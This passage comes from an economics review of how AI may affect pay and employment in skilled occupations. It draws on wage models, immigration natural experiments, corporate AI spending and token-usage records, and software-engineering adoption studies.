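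The narrowing of inequality is more robust than the rise in average pay. Less skilled workers have been slower to take up AI, and when Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adopting it, the wage ratio still falls by 15% but average wages rise by only 0.3%. Job advertisements offer some evidence that AI simplifies work. Since 2022, employers have asked for less expertise in the occupations where the ratings predict that AI makes work easier.

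Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, reach a different conclusion about inequality. They describe a race between productivity and scarcity. AI raises the value of an hour of expert work, but it also lowers the expertise needed to enter the occupation. With AI guidance, for instance, nurse practitioners could do parts of a diagnosis that used to require a physician. As in the earlier example of programmers whose output doubled while their number grew by half, the outcome depends on the demand elasticity.

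Hosseini and Lichtinger's data cover 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations. They used language models to rate how much expertise each task needs with and without AI, then calculated from the ratings how many more workers would qualify for each occupation. They then simulated an economy in which people differ on a single measure of expertise and can take any job for which they have enough.

Occupations in the upper middle of the pay scale get large productivity gains but lose part of the premium they earned for being hard to enter. Pay rises sharply at the very top because few people are close to qualifying, even after AI makes it easier to qualify. Low-paid workers gain indirectly when some of their colleagues move into better-paid occupations. Overall, pay gaps between occupations widen because easier entry offsets only part of the effect of higher productivity.

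A second version accounts for how long it takes to retrain for each occupation. In this version, easier entry alone reduces inequality between occupations by about 9% in the long run, and roughly 80% of that reduction occurs within nine years. Many workers enter well-paid cognitive occupations, and pay there falls.

The two pairs of economists disagree about inequality partly because they measure different things. Althoff and Reichardt compare individual workers, so their result includes people who catch up with colleagues in the same job. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare occupations. The productivity gains in their model are also larger in expert occupations, whereas augmentation in Althoff and Reichardt's model hardly changes relative pay. The two pairs agree more about skilled work than their headline results suggest, because in both models an occupation that becomes easier to enter attracts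 workers and loses some of its pay advantage. Both also rely on language models' ratings of how much easier AI makes a task, which Hosseini and Lichtinger admit are hard to check.

### If employers set wages

Most of these models assume competitive labor markets, in which workers earn the value of their marginal product. In *The Great AI Displacement*, an essay on the blog Naked Capitalism, Lazarevski criticizes an earlier version of Althoff and Reichardt's paper for making this assumption. He argues that workers and employers bargain over wages, and that employers usually have more bargaining power and will keep part of any productivity gain. He expects them to keep more of the gain from less skilled workers, who are easier to replace. In his view, simplification would let employers keep even more by enlarging the pool of applicants, so inequality could grow rather than shrink as Althoff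 and Reichardt expect.

Lazarevski gives no estimates, but we can calculate how much bargaining power would have to change. Suppose workers now receive 80% of their marginal product and AI raises that product by 28%. If their share stays at 80%, their pay also rises by 28%. For the whole gain to go to employers, the workers' share would have to fall to 62.5%. To cancel the 24% drop in the wage ratio, low-paid workers' share would have to fall to about 61% while high-paid workers' share stayed at 80%.

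Employer power wouldn't overturn the results unless AI increased it a lot. In Carpena and Galle's extended model, workers and employers bargain over the gains from each hire, and workers get a fixed share. The pay changes are almost identical to those in the competitive version.

Lazarevski's argument, however, is about a shrinking share, which assuming a fixed share rules out. The threat to skilled workers is greatest in occupations that AI opens to newcomers. More applicants there would lower the value of the marginal hour, as in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, and could also weaken the bargaining position of everyone already employed. Lazarevski is also right that Althoff and Reichardt's model has no unemployment, so it can't include the losses of people who spend a year looking for their next job.

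### A fixed shock for each occupation

All five models start from a list of what AI can do in each occupation, and none of them predicts how much compute each occupation will get. The table shows what an additional use of AI costs in each model.

| Model | How AI affects an occupation | What AI costs |
|---|---|---|
| Carpena and Galle | Makes its machines more productive | The same for everyone, however much the economy uses |
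| Fan | Reduces the share of tasks people do | A constant price for capital |
| Koca | Takes over a fixed share of tasks | Nothing, at any scale |
| Althoff and Reichardt | Automates, speeds up and simplifies tasks | Automation uses scarce capital, but the other two are free |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Saves time and makes entry easier | Nothing, because ratings set the size of both effects |

Althoff and Reichardt's model comes closest to including a limit on AI that all occupations share. Automated tasks in every occupation use the same stock of capital, so automating more of them raises its rent. But that stock includes every kind of capital, and in the model a lawyer who works faster with AI uses none of it. In the other models, law firms can use as much AI as they like without making it more expensive for hospitals.

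The labor demand formula shows how a common price of compute would affect pay. Suppose AI makes up 30% of costs in both engineering and accounting. Engineering AI improves and needs only a quarter as much compute, while heavy demand from other users doubles the price of compute. The cost of AI therefore halves for engineering firms and doubles for accounting firms. With a substitution elasticity of 2, a demand elasticity of 1 and a reallocation elasticity of 1, engineers' pay falls by about 9% and accountants' pay rises by about 9%, even though nothing about accounting has changed.

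The improvement in engineering would not double the price of compute by itself. In Restrepo's economy, halving the compute needed for an occupation with 1% of spending raised the price by only 0.7%. Much larger uses of compute, such as training new models or writing most of the world's software, would be needed to raise the price enough to protect accountants. The protection would also disappear if demand were elastic enough. With a demand elasticity of 3 in both occupations, the same changes raise engineers' pay by about 6% and lower accountants' pay by about 5%, because accountants then benefit from cheap AI and are hurt by the higher price of compute.

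## Natural experiments: earlier shocks to skilled occupations

The estimated models take workers' responses from past data but simulate the arrival of AI. A few times in recent decades, a large supply of skill actually entered some occupations and not others, for reasons that had little to do with pay there. Economists call such events natural experiments, and the collapse of the Soviet Union produced two. Several hundred Soviet mathematicians joined the small American mathematics profession, and several hundred thousand people with all kinds of training moved to Israel.

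### Soviet mathematicians and a fixed number of posts

During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians had little contact and specialized in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States.

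Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, scored 29,392 American mathematicians by how closely their fields matched the Soviets' before 1990, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. They then compared how output changed after 1992 for mathematicians whose fields overlapped with the Soviets' and for those whose fields didn't. The Soviet émigrés made up only about 1% of the profession but published four times as many papers per person as the average American mathematician. Universities created few extra posts for them. Mathematics departments that grant doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later.

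After 1992, the output of an American with a perfect match fell by 0.13 papers a year relative to that of someone who scored 0. Over 17 years that adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of the 6.8 that the average American published. Few Americans matched the Soviets so closely, although Borjas and Doran describe the 2.2 papers as the average American's loss. The average score among American thesis advisors was 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers, or 3%.

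Young mathematicians suffered most. A perfect match tripled the chance that a mathematician with less than 10 years of experience would stop publishing in any given year, but it made little difference for those with at least 20 years. New graduates also had trouble finding work, and 12% of new American mathematics Ph.D.s were unemployed in 1991.

The table compares the number of papers Americans published each year from 1992 to 1999 with the number predicted from their earlier careers. The most exposed group is the quarter of Americans whose fields were most similar to the Soviets'.

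| Group | Predicted papers per year | Actual papers per year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter | 5,062 | 4,015 | −21% |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +2% |
| Least exposed quarter | 901 | 1,253 | +39% |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 | – |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 | −2% |

The émigrés' papers roughly replaced the ones that Americans no longer wrote. In a second calculation, which runs to 2008, the most exposed group still fell short by 529 papers a year. The shortfall for all Americans was only 149, which is within the margin of error. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a loss to direct competitors than for a loss to the whole profession.

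Some Americans may have benefited from the newcomers' knowledge. Among highly exposed mathematicians, those who wrote papers with an émigré produced as much highly cited work as before, while the others produced less. But the émigrés may have chosen stronger coauthors.

Borjas and Doran measured papers and careers, not pay. When the number of posts is fixed and salaries change slowly, extra supply mainly affects who gets a post. An AI system doesn't take up a faculty post, but it can compete for journal space and readers' attention. Borjas and Doran found signs of this kind of competition in the 10 countries with the most mathematicians. Losses were larger where more émigrés settled, and also where mathematicians published more in internationally shared journals. Ten countries are a small sample, but the journal finding suggests that people can lose out to competitors who aren't applying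 for the same jobs.

### Foreign programmers in a growing industry

American technology companies could hire more people when foreign programmers arrived. Many of these programmers came on H-1B visas, which let companies temporarily hire foreigners for jobs that require specialized skills. Bound, Khanna and Morales (2017), in *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the U.S.*, built a model of the whole economy, fitted it to data from 1994 to 2001, and simulated what would have happened without the immigrants.

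Without these immigrants, computer scientists' wages in 2001 would have been 2.6 to 5.1% higher, and 6.1 to 10.8% more Americans would have worked in the field. If the low estimate for wages goes with the low estimate for employment, and the high with the high, immigration reduced American employment in the field by about 2% for each 1% it reduced wages.

Immigration helped consumers by raising the output of information technology by 1.9 to 2.5% and lowering its price. Workers whose skills complemented programming earned more, and technology companies made substantially higher profits. Khanna told Fortune (2017) that bankers on Wall Street, for example, may have better software because of foreign programmers without realizing it. The follow-up study from which Khanna drew this example estimated that combined American and Indian incomes were 0.36% higher by 2010. As with the stocking makers,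 one occupation bore a noticeable loss while many people each gained a little.

The losses were limited partly because programmers had other options. Bound and colleagues note that immigration hurts skilled workers much less if they have good alternatives outside the sectors that immigrants enter. Khanna told WGBH (2017) that the technology boom also created demand for managers and other staff, and that American students moved toward related, better-paid subjects.

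This evidence is weaker than the evidence on mathematicians because nobody observed the economy without the immigrants. If a model treats foreign and American programmers as close substitutes, extra programmers will tend to lower pay almost by assumption. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how large the loss was than of whether there was one. The model does include the work that immigrants' innovations create for other programmers, but in the simulations this wasn't enough to prevent the loss.

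### Immigration across the Israeli economy

The influx into Israel was much larger and more spread out. Friedberg (2001) reports in *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market* that Israel's population grew by 12% between 1990 and 1994, after the Soviet Union lifted its restrictions on emigration. The immigrants had on average one more year of schooling than other Israelis. By 1994, 11.5% of employed immigrants worked in scientific and academic professions, compared with 11.0% of other employed Israelis.

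Many others had to take jobs below their training. Their most common occupations in the Soviet Union had been engineer, manager, physician and teacher. In Israel, the most common were service worker, welder and housemaid.

In the 1997 working-paper version, Friedberg first compared Israelis' pay growth from 1989 to 1994 between occupations that took in more immigrants and those that took in fewer. An inflow equal to 10% of an occupation's Israeli workers left Israelis' pay there about 3% lower than it would otherwise have been. In a simple model in which nobody changes occupation, this implies a demand elasticity of about 3.

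This comparison can reverse cause and effect. Suppose welders' pay was already stagnating, and immigrants became welders because they didn't speak enough Hebrew for better jobs. Pay would then grow slowly in the occupations immigrants entered even if they had no effect on it.

Friedberg corrected for this by using the immigrants' former occupations. Former engineers were more likely than former teachers to look for engineering work in Israel, and they had chosen engineering years earlier for reasons unrelated to Israeli pay. The number of former engineers among the immigrants therefore predicted part of the influx into Israeli engineering. Friedberg estimated the effect on pay from this part alone, a method called instrumental variables.

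The estimate changed sign, with the same 10% influx now associated with a 7% increase in pay, though the margin of error runs from a loss of about 1% to a gain of about 17%. Friedberg concluded that immigrants had gone into occupations with low pay and slow pay growth and had not caused the slow growth. A later study by Goldner and Paserman, *Mass Migration to Israel and Natives' Employment Transitions*, found a similar pattern in job losses. Israelis were more likely to lose their jobs where there were more immigrants, but for men the link became much weaker after the researchers accounted for where immigrants chose to work.

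The correction relies on former occupations to predict new ones, which they do poorly because so many engineers became welders. In the data on whole occupations, the estimated link between the two is only twice its standard error, which is usually too weak for this method to be reliable. The link is stronger in the data on individual workers, which gave the 7% figure.

A true increase in pay would mean that immigrants complemented Israelis in the same occupation. Friedberg mentions anecdotes from high-tech firms and medicine, where immigrants took entry-level jobs and Israelis moved up to supervise them. AI could have the same effect if it did junior work and people supervised it.

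Comparing occupations also can't reveal a fall in pay that affects all of them equally, as one would expect from an influx spread across occupations. Average real wages in Israel did fall for three years from 1989, but a Palestinian uprising and the Gulf War were also affecting the economy. In the textbook production function used for the million AI workers, 12% more labor would lower the average wage by about 4% if capital is fixed. But *The Integration of Immigrants from the Former Soviet Union* (Eckstein and Weiss, 2001) found that capital per unit of labor stayed almost constant after adjusting for immigrants' skills. In that case, the production function predicts no lasting fall.

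For AI, the bias could easily run in the opposite direction. Firms have the most reason to use AI where labor is expensive, which is often where demand for workers is growing. That demand would then support pay in occupations that use a lot of AI, and a simple comparison with other occupations would understate the harm from AI.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Immigration adds workers to an occupation, whereas machines usually take over some of its tasks. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two occupations that both lost many routine tasks to computers. The table shows the paper's figures, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation.

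| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The number of accounting clerks fell by 32% and their pay rose by 39%. The number of inventory clerks rose by 175% and their pay fell by 13%. Average pay across all occupations rose by roughly 25% over the same period, so relative to other workers, accounting clerks' pay rose by only about 10% and inventory clerks' pay fell by about 30%.

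Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over. They assume that everyone in an occupation has to do all of its remaining tasks, so the hardest one determines who is qualified. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with problems that require specialized knowledge. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. Computers took over inventory clerks' harder tasks, such as calculating prices, and left them to count, stock and weigh goods. Almost anyone could now do the job, and newcomers held down pay.

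To test this explanation, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. They rated a task as more expert if its description used words that are rare in everyday reading and closely tied to a particular field. Proofreaders, for instance, lost simple tasks such as placing the proof and the copy side by side, so the average expertise of their remaining tasks rose. When the expertise an occupation required rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, pay rose by 1.8% and employment fell by 5%. Adding 10% more tasks at the same level of expertise raised pay by about 3% and employment by about 14%.

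The pattern is statistically clear, but on its own the change in expertise accounts for less than 4% of the variation in wage growth between occupations. Autor and Thompson also can't tell how much of the change in pay went to people who stayed in their jobs and how much came from a change in who did the work. For example, if the least skilled accounting clerks left, average pay would rise even if nobody got a raise.

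Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because customers wanted little additional bookkeeping. The model excludes this explanation because it assumes a demand elasticity above 1, which means that higher productivity alone can't reduce employment. Four occupations, including telephone operators, also shrank dramatically in a way the model doesn't predict, because it assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks for people.

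If Autor and Thompson are right, an occupation's pay can't be predicted only from how much AI labor it gets. AI that writes a lawyer's routine letters could make the remaining work scarcer and better paid, although fewer lawyers might be needed. If AI instead supplied the legal judgment, less qualified people could do the job, which could lower pay, as in the models of easier entry. Autor and Thompson's model assumes that machines become capable of simple tasks before expert ones, but AI may not follow that order.

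### How AI labor differs from immigrants

Immigrants spend much of their pay where they live. The newcomers to Israel needed apartments, dentists and schools, so they increased the demand for labor as well as the supply. The money that firms pay for AI labor goes to the owners of models, chips and power plants, who may spend it in another country or invest it in more chips. This difference makes AI worse for local workers than immigration, especially when the new labor is spread across the economy. The difference matters less when the new labor enters a single occupation, because foreign programmers were never a large share of software customers.

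Each immigrant also adds only one worker, whereas a company can run as many copies of an AI system as it has compute for. The influxes that economists have studied were therefore small compared with what AI could bring. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, a 5% increase in an occupation's labor lowers its pay by about 3%, but a tenfold increase lowers it by 78%. We can't infer much about the effect of such a large influx from the few percent that programmers lost in 2001.

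Another difference between AI and immigration favors workers. A foreign engineer who joins an American firm adds working hours without taking them from another American industry. AI labor in engineering uses compute that could be used elsewhere, and this opportunity cost limits how far AI can push down engineers' pay. By contrast, an immigrant engineer whose only alternative is welding might accept little more than a welder's pay.

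Finally, companies can move compute from one occupation to another faster than a trained immigrant can change professions. Existing workers are as slow to switch as immigrants because they often have to retrain. Wages partly recover only once enough of these workers have left the occupation, so a sudden influx of AI labor hurts them more than a gradual one. American students in the 1990s could avoid foreign competition by choosing a related subject, but AI may enter that subject before today's students graduate.

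The same speed can shorten a slump in pay. Immigrant programmers have good reason to stay in programming even when its pay falls, because their training is worth most there. But owners of compute can move it as soon as another use pays more, and pay in the occupation it leaves can then start to recover.

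## Spending and usage records: which occupations get the compute

A large share of AI compute has so far gone to software, though its owners could spread it over many occupations. AI companies publish figures on what their customers do with AI, and payment companies publish what firms spend on it. No set of figures covers all AI use, and some count conversations while others count tokens or dollars. The unit matters because coding agents, which carry out many steps without waiting for the user, use far more tokens than chatbots.

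### Software's share of AI use

The Anthropic Economic Index matches each session with Claude to the occupation that normally does that kind of task. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up roughly 30% of use in the June edition (Anthropic, 2026), while those occupations make up 4% of American employment. In the March edition, which covers a week in February, they made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai (Anthropic, 2026).

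Counting conversations understates how much compute software work gets. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported that about 17% of ChatGPT and Codex users at organizations outside OpenAI used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex produced 63.3% of those organizations' output tokens, according to Virtualization Review (2026). The average Codex user therefore got at least eight times as many output tokens as the average ChatGPT-only user. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) counts about 20% of Codex users as knowledge workers rather than developers, so some of those tokens went into reports and spreadsheets.

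Consumers use AI differently. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* describes a study of 1.5 million ChatGPT queries, of which over 70% were unrelated to work and only a small percentage involved coding.

| Users | What is counted | Share for software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, spring 2026 | Sessions | About 30% |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | Conversations | 35% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, early 2025 | Tokens | About 11% |
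| OpenRouter, late 2025 | Tokens | Over 50% |
| Organizations using ChatGPT and Codex, June 2026 | Output tokens | Up to 63% through Codex |
| Consumers using ChatGPT, 2025 | Queries | A small percentage |

Software's share of spending is probably higher than its share of tokens. Suppose 30% of conversations are about software and each uses three times as many tokens as other conversations. Software then accounts for 56% of tokens. If its tokens also cost twice as much because developers choose more capable models, its share of spending is 72%. These multiples are illustrative, but Anthropic found that conversations about building apps use over three times as many tokens as the median conversation. Its most capable models at the time also handled 54% of sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, but only 10% of other conversations.

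The actual allocation therefore lies between the concentrated and spread extremes. The table shows how this allocation would affect pay in computer and mathematical occupations if AI were a perfect substitute for the workers in them. The table assumes a demand elasticity of 1.5 and 6.4 million workers, 4% of a workforce of 160 million. The larger amount of AI labor is Epoch AI's middle estimate for OpenAI, and the table assumes all of it serves American customers.

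| Share of AI labor going to software | Pay with 1 million AI workers | Pay with 7 million AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −3% | −17% |
| 50% | −5% | −25% |
| 100% | −9% | −39% |

Within Claude's work-related use, compute tends to go to better-paid occupations, as it would if owners rented it to the highest bidder. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. For example, marketing managers earn 2.2 times as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens.

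This resembles Restrepo's formula, in which pay is proportional to the compute that would replace an hour of work, but not all occupations fit it. Pharmacists earn 2.8 times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only a twentieth as many tokens. Tokens per conversation are also a poor measure of the compute needed to replace an hour of work, since one conversation may replace five minutes of work and another a whole day.

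### Spending per employee

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks AI spending at more than 70,000 American businesses. In June 2026, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reported monthly spending of $7,449 per employee in the top 1% of firms, $611 in the top 10% and $11.38 at the median firm. According to TechInformed, Ramp counts subscriptions to chatbots and coding agents, tokens that firms buy for their own software, and rented computing capacity.

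*‘AI-pilled’ firms spend $7,500 per employee each month on AI* (2026) puts an engineer's monthly pay at roughly $16,000, more than twice the top figure. Ramp concludes that few firms, if any, spend as much on AI as on engineers' salaries. But it divides each firm's spending by all employees, including salespeople and accountants. If engineers do all the spending and make up less than 47% of the staff, a firm at the top figure spends more on AI per engineer than it pays each one. However, the bill may include compute for training a model or running a product for customers, which doesn't do engineers' work.

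AI spending per employee in the top 1% of companies grew by 14.1% in the month before the June report. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* shows that it was still about $7,400 in July, compared with the $8,500 or so it would have reached after another month at that rate. The median rose slightly, to $11.95.

Ramp's customers are not a random sample of firms, but a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found a similar gap. More than half of firms expected to spend at most $200 per employee in 2026, while the top 10% planned to spend at least $2,800 (Atlanta Fed, 2026). Ramp's median comes to about $137 a year.

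A small AI bill can still buy many hours of work. *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) gives the price of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October, as $0.50 per million output tokens. At that price, $137 buys 274 million tokens, enough for 274 hours of standard office work if each hour takes 1 million tokens, as in the five-tier model. This estimate excludes the cost of the text the model reads and assumes that a small model can do the work.

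### Token budgets next to salaries

A few companies have compared their spending on compute and staff. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said in Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees." This is weak evidence that AI is replacing people, because his team builds Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, and the bill may include training them. A physics laboratory can also spend more on equipment than on physicists without replacing any of them.

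Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips used to produce AI tokens, wants engineers to use more compute. In a March 2026 speech, he proposed giving them tokens worth about half of their base pay on top of their salary (Angelo, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang thinks $1 trillion won’t be enough*). Huang was therefore treating AI as a complement to engineers. He also said on a podcast that he would be alarmed if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 of tokens (3DTested, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia engineers should use AI tokens*).

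Companies that buy the tokens have been more cautious. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month. The limit applies separately to each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's original report, *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), though Fortune (2026) describes it only as a limit per employee. The programmer Willison calculates that an engineer with two tools could spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's American engineers. Goldman Sachs similarly estimates that some software companies spend about 10% of their engineering labor costs on AI (quoted in Tech Brew, 2026).

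Apple lowered the daily AI spending limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October and may lower it to $100 for some teams, according to unnamed people with knowledge of the change cited in Bloomberg's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026).

The table gives these amounts per year, assuming 250 eight-hour working days. The last column shows how many H100 rentals the money would cover during those hours at October's price of $2.74 an hour. Firms that buy tokens get less compute than this, because token prices also cover AI companies' other costs and profits.

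| Spending or limit | Per employee per year | H100s during working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm (Ramp) | $137 | 0.03 |
| Top 10% of firms (Ramp) | $7,300 | 1.3 |
| Uber's limit, two tools | $36,000 | 6.6 |
| Apple's limit for some engineers since October | $50,000 | 9.1 |
| Top 1% of firms (Ramp) | $89,000 | 16 |
| Huang's target for a $500,000 engineer | $250,000 | 46 |

The limits are consistent with AI still being worth its price, because employees don't pay for their own tokens and so have little reason to stop when another dollar of tokens produces less than a dollar of value. Fortune reports that Meta and Amazon gave staff incentives to use more AI, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing." Limits are a crude way to cut the least valuable uses, and they suggest that token counts from early 2026 overstate how much useful AI labor software companies were getting.

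### Whether compute is scarce enough to protect pay

A chip shortage protects an engineer's pay only if the compute needed to replace an hour of the engineer's work is worth about as much in other uses as the engineer earns in that hour.

Chips were hard to get for much of 2026. *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the main complaint from research head Bryan Catanzaro's staff was that they wanted more GPUs. When he asks Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for more, the answer may be "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold." Giving chips to its own researchers has an opportunity cost for Nvidia, which can sell each one for over $30,000. One-year rents for an H100 rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, although prices on some contracts for newer chips fell sharply in November.

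But even October's rent of $2.74 per H100-hour is only about 3% of the $96 an hour an engineer earns on $16,000 a month. At that rent, opportunity cost protects the full $96 only if AI needs 35 H100-hours to do an hour of engineering work. That is slightly above the five-tier model's assumed range for expert work, and far above Zhu's guess of 0.5 to 2. Scarce compute may therefore protect wages for the hardest engineering work, but probably not for routine programming.

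Token prices have moved in both directions. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs roughly a tenth as much as the previous Haiku. In the spring, AI companies were raising prices or cutting the usage included in subscriptions, and Anthropic changed its pricing after a surge in demand. Customers can also pay less by switching models. Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models went from a small fraction of OpenRouter's use to over half between March and July 2026, while revenue per token fell by about 60%. Part of that fall came from customers switching models, so it overstates how much cheaper any particular model became.

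Each task now uses more tokens. The average request on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 input tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, and programming requests often exceeded 20,000. If the price per token falls by 90% but an hour's work takes 20 times as many tokens, the cost of that hour doubles.

Total spending has risen even as tokens got cheaper, which Fortune and Catanzaro both link to the Jevons paradox. A demand elasticity above 1 would produce this rise, but models also became more capable over the same period, so firms would have bought more tokens even at a constant price. We therefore can't infer the elasticity from the rise in spending.

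### How many AI workers the chips could run

Estimates of the number of AI workers are even less certain than estimates of their cost. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, for example, had a very wide range.

Anthropic's usage gives some idea of how much AI labor a company might use if it had easy access. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. If all 6.4 million Americans in computer and mathematical occupations used agents at this rate, they would need 38 million agents during working hours. At one H100-hour per agent-hour, that would take about 13 million H100s running around the clock, more than seven times OpenAI's stock. Compute could become a serious constraint if other companies start to work as Anthropic does.

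The amount of AI labor in an hour of agent time varies, however. An agent might do a day of human work in that hour, or it might spend the hour waiting for a test to finish or producing something nobody uses. Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as the bottleneck at Anthropic, where even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. As long as someone has to check the output, adding chips increases AI labor less than it increases the number of agents, and people who are good at checking become more valuable.

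### Why software came first

Programming has several advantages for AI use that other skilled occupations have only in part. Both the AI and its user can find many mistakes within seconds by running and testing a program, whereas a lawyer may not learn for years that a contract was badly drafted. Developers can also train models using automatic tests and the huge supply of public code on the internet. Programmers are well paid, so saving an hour of their time is worth a lot. They also build the AI tools, and can try a new one without waiting for another department to install it.

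High pay can't be the main reason, because pharmacists are well paid too and conversations about their tasks use few tokens. How long the concentration lasts depends on which of the other reasons matter most. If software leads mainly because programmers adopt new tools early, other occupations should catch up within a few years. Anthropic's March report favors this explanation for the changing mix of conversations on Claude.ai, where early users focused on valuable tasks such as coding and later users brought a wider range of tasks. If software leads mainly because code is easy to check, AI labor could stay concentrated in software and a few similar fields for much longer.

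AI use is becoming less concentrated by some measures. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026. OpenAI says that knowledge workers' use of Codex is growing more than three times as fast as developers'. If the number of developers using Codex grew by 10% a month and the number of other users by 30%, the two groups would be the same size in about eight months.

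But much of the change on Claude.ai came from shifts in personal use and coding rather than from other professions. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, and coding moved to Anthropic's API, through which software calls the model directly. The ten most common tasks on the API grew from 28% to 33% of its use between August and February.

AI use can also spread across occupations while compute becomes more concentrated. Between November 2025 and June 2026, monthly output tokens at OpenAI grew 13-fold for the median employee in a legal role and more than 50-fold for the median researcher, who already used more.

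### Replacing or assisting the worker

Equal spending on AI could have opposite effects on engineers' pay. Two software companies might each spend $36,000 a year on AI for every engineer, but one builds more features with the same staff while the other builds the same features with fewer people.

Anthropic tries to distinguish assistance from replacement by looking at how people work with Claude. In conversations about better-paid work, Claude writes 1.34 times as much per turn and users take 1.53 times as many turns as in conversations about the worst-paid work. Because users and Claude both contribute more, Anthropic thinks the pattern looks more like assistance. But an engineer who works closely with Claude may still finish alone a project that used to need two engineers, and someone who delegates a whole task may use the time for work that only they can do.

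The records also classify sessions by task, not by the user's occupation. Managers made up 23% of respondents in Anthropic's survey of Claude users, but management tasks account for only 4% of sessions, so managers evidently use Claude for other kinds of work. If a manager has Claude write a small program, the session counts as software work even if no programmer was involved. The program might replace a job for a freelancer, or it might be something the manager would never have paid for.

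Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies are all Anthropic's customers, and interviews can't establish how many jobs AI prevented. But the interviews suggest that firms may replace workers mainly by leaving positions unfilled, which wouldn't show up in token counts or AI budgets.

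## Adoption studies and trials in software engineering

Token counts and AI budgets measure how much compute goes to software, but not how much engineering work it produces. To estimate output gains, researchers compare what firms or developers produce before and after they start using AI tools. Three large studies from 2026 found increases ranging from less than 12% to 180%. Much of the gap arises because researchers measure output at different stages between writing code and putting it to use.

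A developer saves changes in small bundles called commits. The developer then submits a group of commits as a pull request, so that colleagues can review the changes before they become part of the shared code. A release is a version that goes out to users.

### 718 firms before and after adoption

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records come from Jellyfish, whose software shows companies what their engineering teams are doing. They include code changes, calendar entries and tasks in the project tracker Jira, so Chen and Stratton could follow work from the first lines of code to a finished feature.

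Firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared the change at each firm after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all. If commits rise by 25% at an adopting firm and by 5% at the others, the estimated effect of AI is about 20%. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth.

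The table shows the effects of coding assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, and of the more independent coding agents.

| Outcome | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | No detectable rise | No detectable rise, and probably no more than 12% |

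The 12% is the upper end of the margin of error. The true gain from agents could be zero, but it could also be 10%, which for a company with 100 engineers would be like hiring 10 more. The result shows that finished work grew much less than code did, but agents may still be useful.

To check whether tasks had become bigger, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time. In a post on an earlier version of the study, Jellyfish suggests that engineers may have spent the time they saved on extra tests or on cleaning up old code, which is valuable work but doesn't count as a new feature.

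Chen and Stratton's explanation is that code review has become a bottleneck because engineers produce code faster than their colleagues can check it. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revisions.

### What "no effect on employment" leaves open

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment either. For agents, they ruled out declines of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff and 13.8% in its engineering staff.

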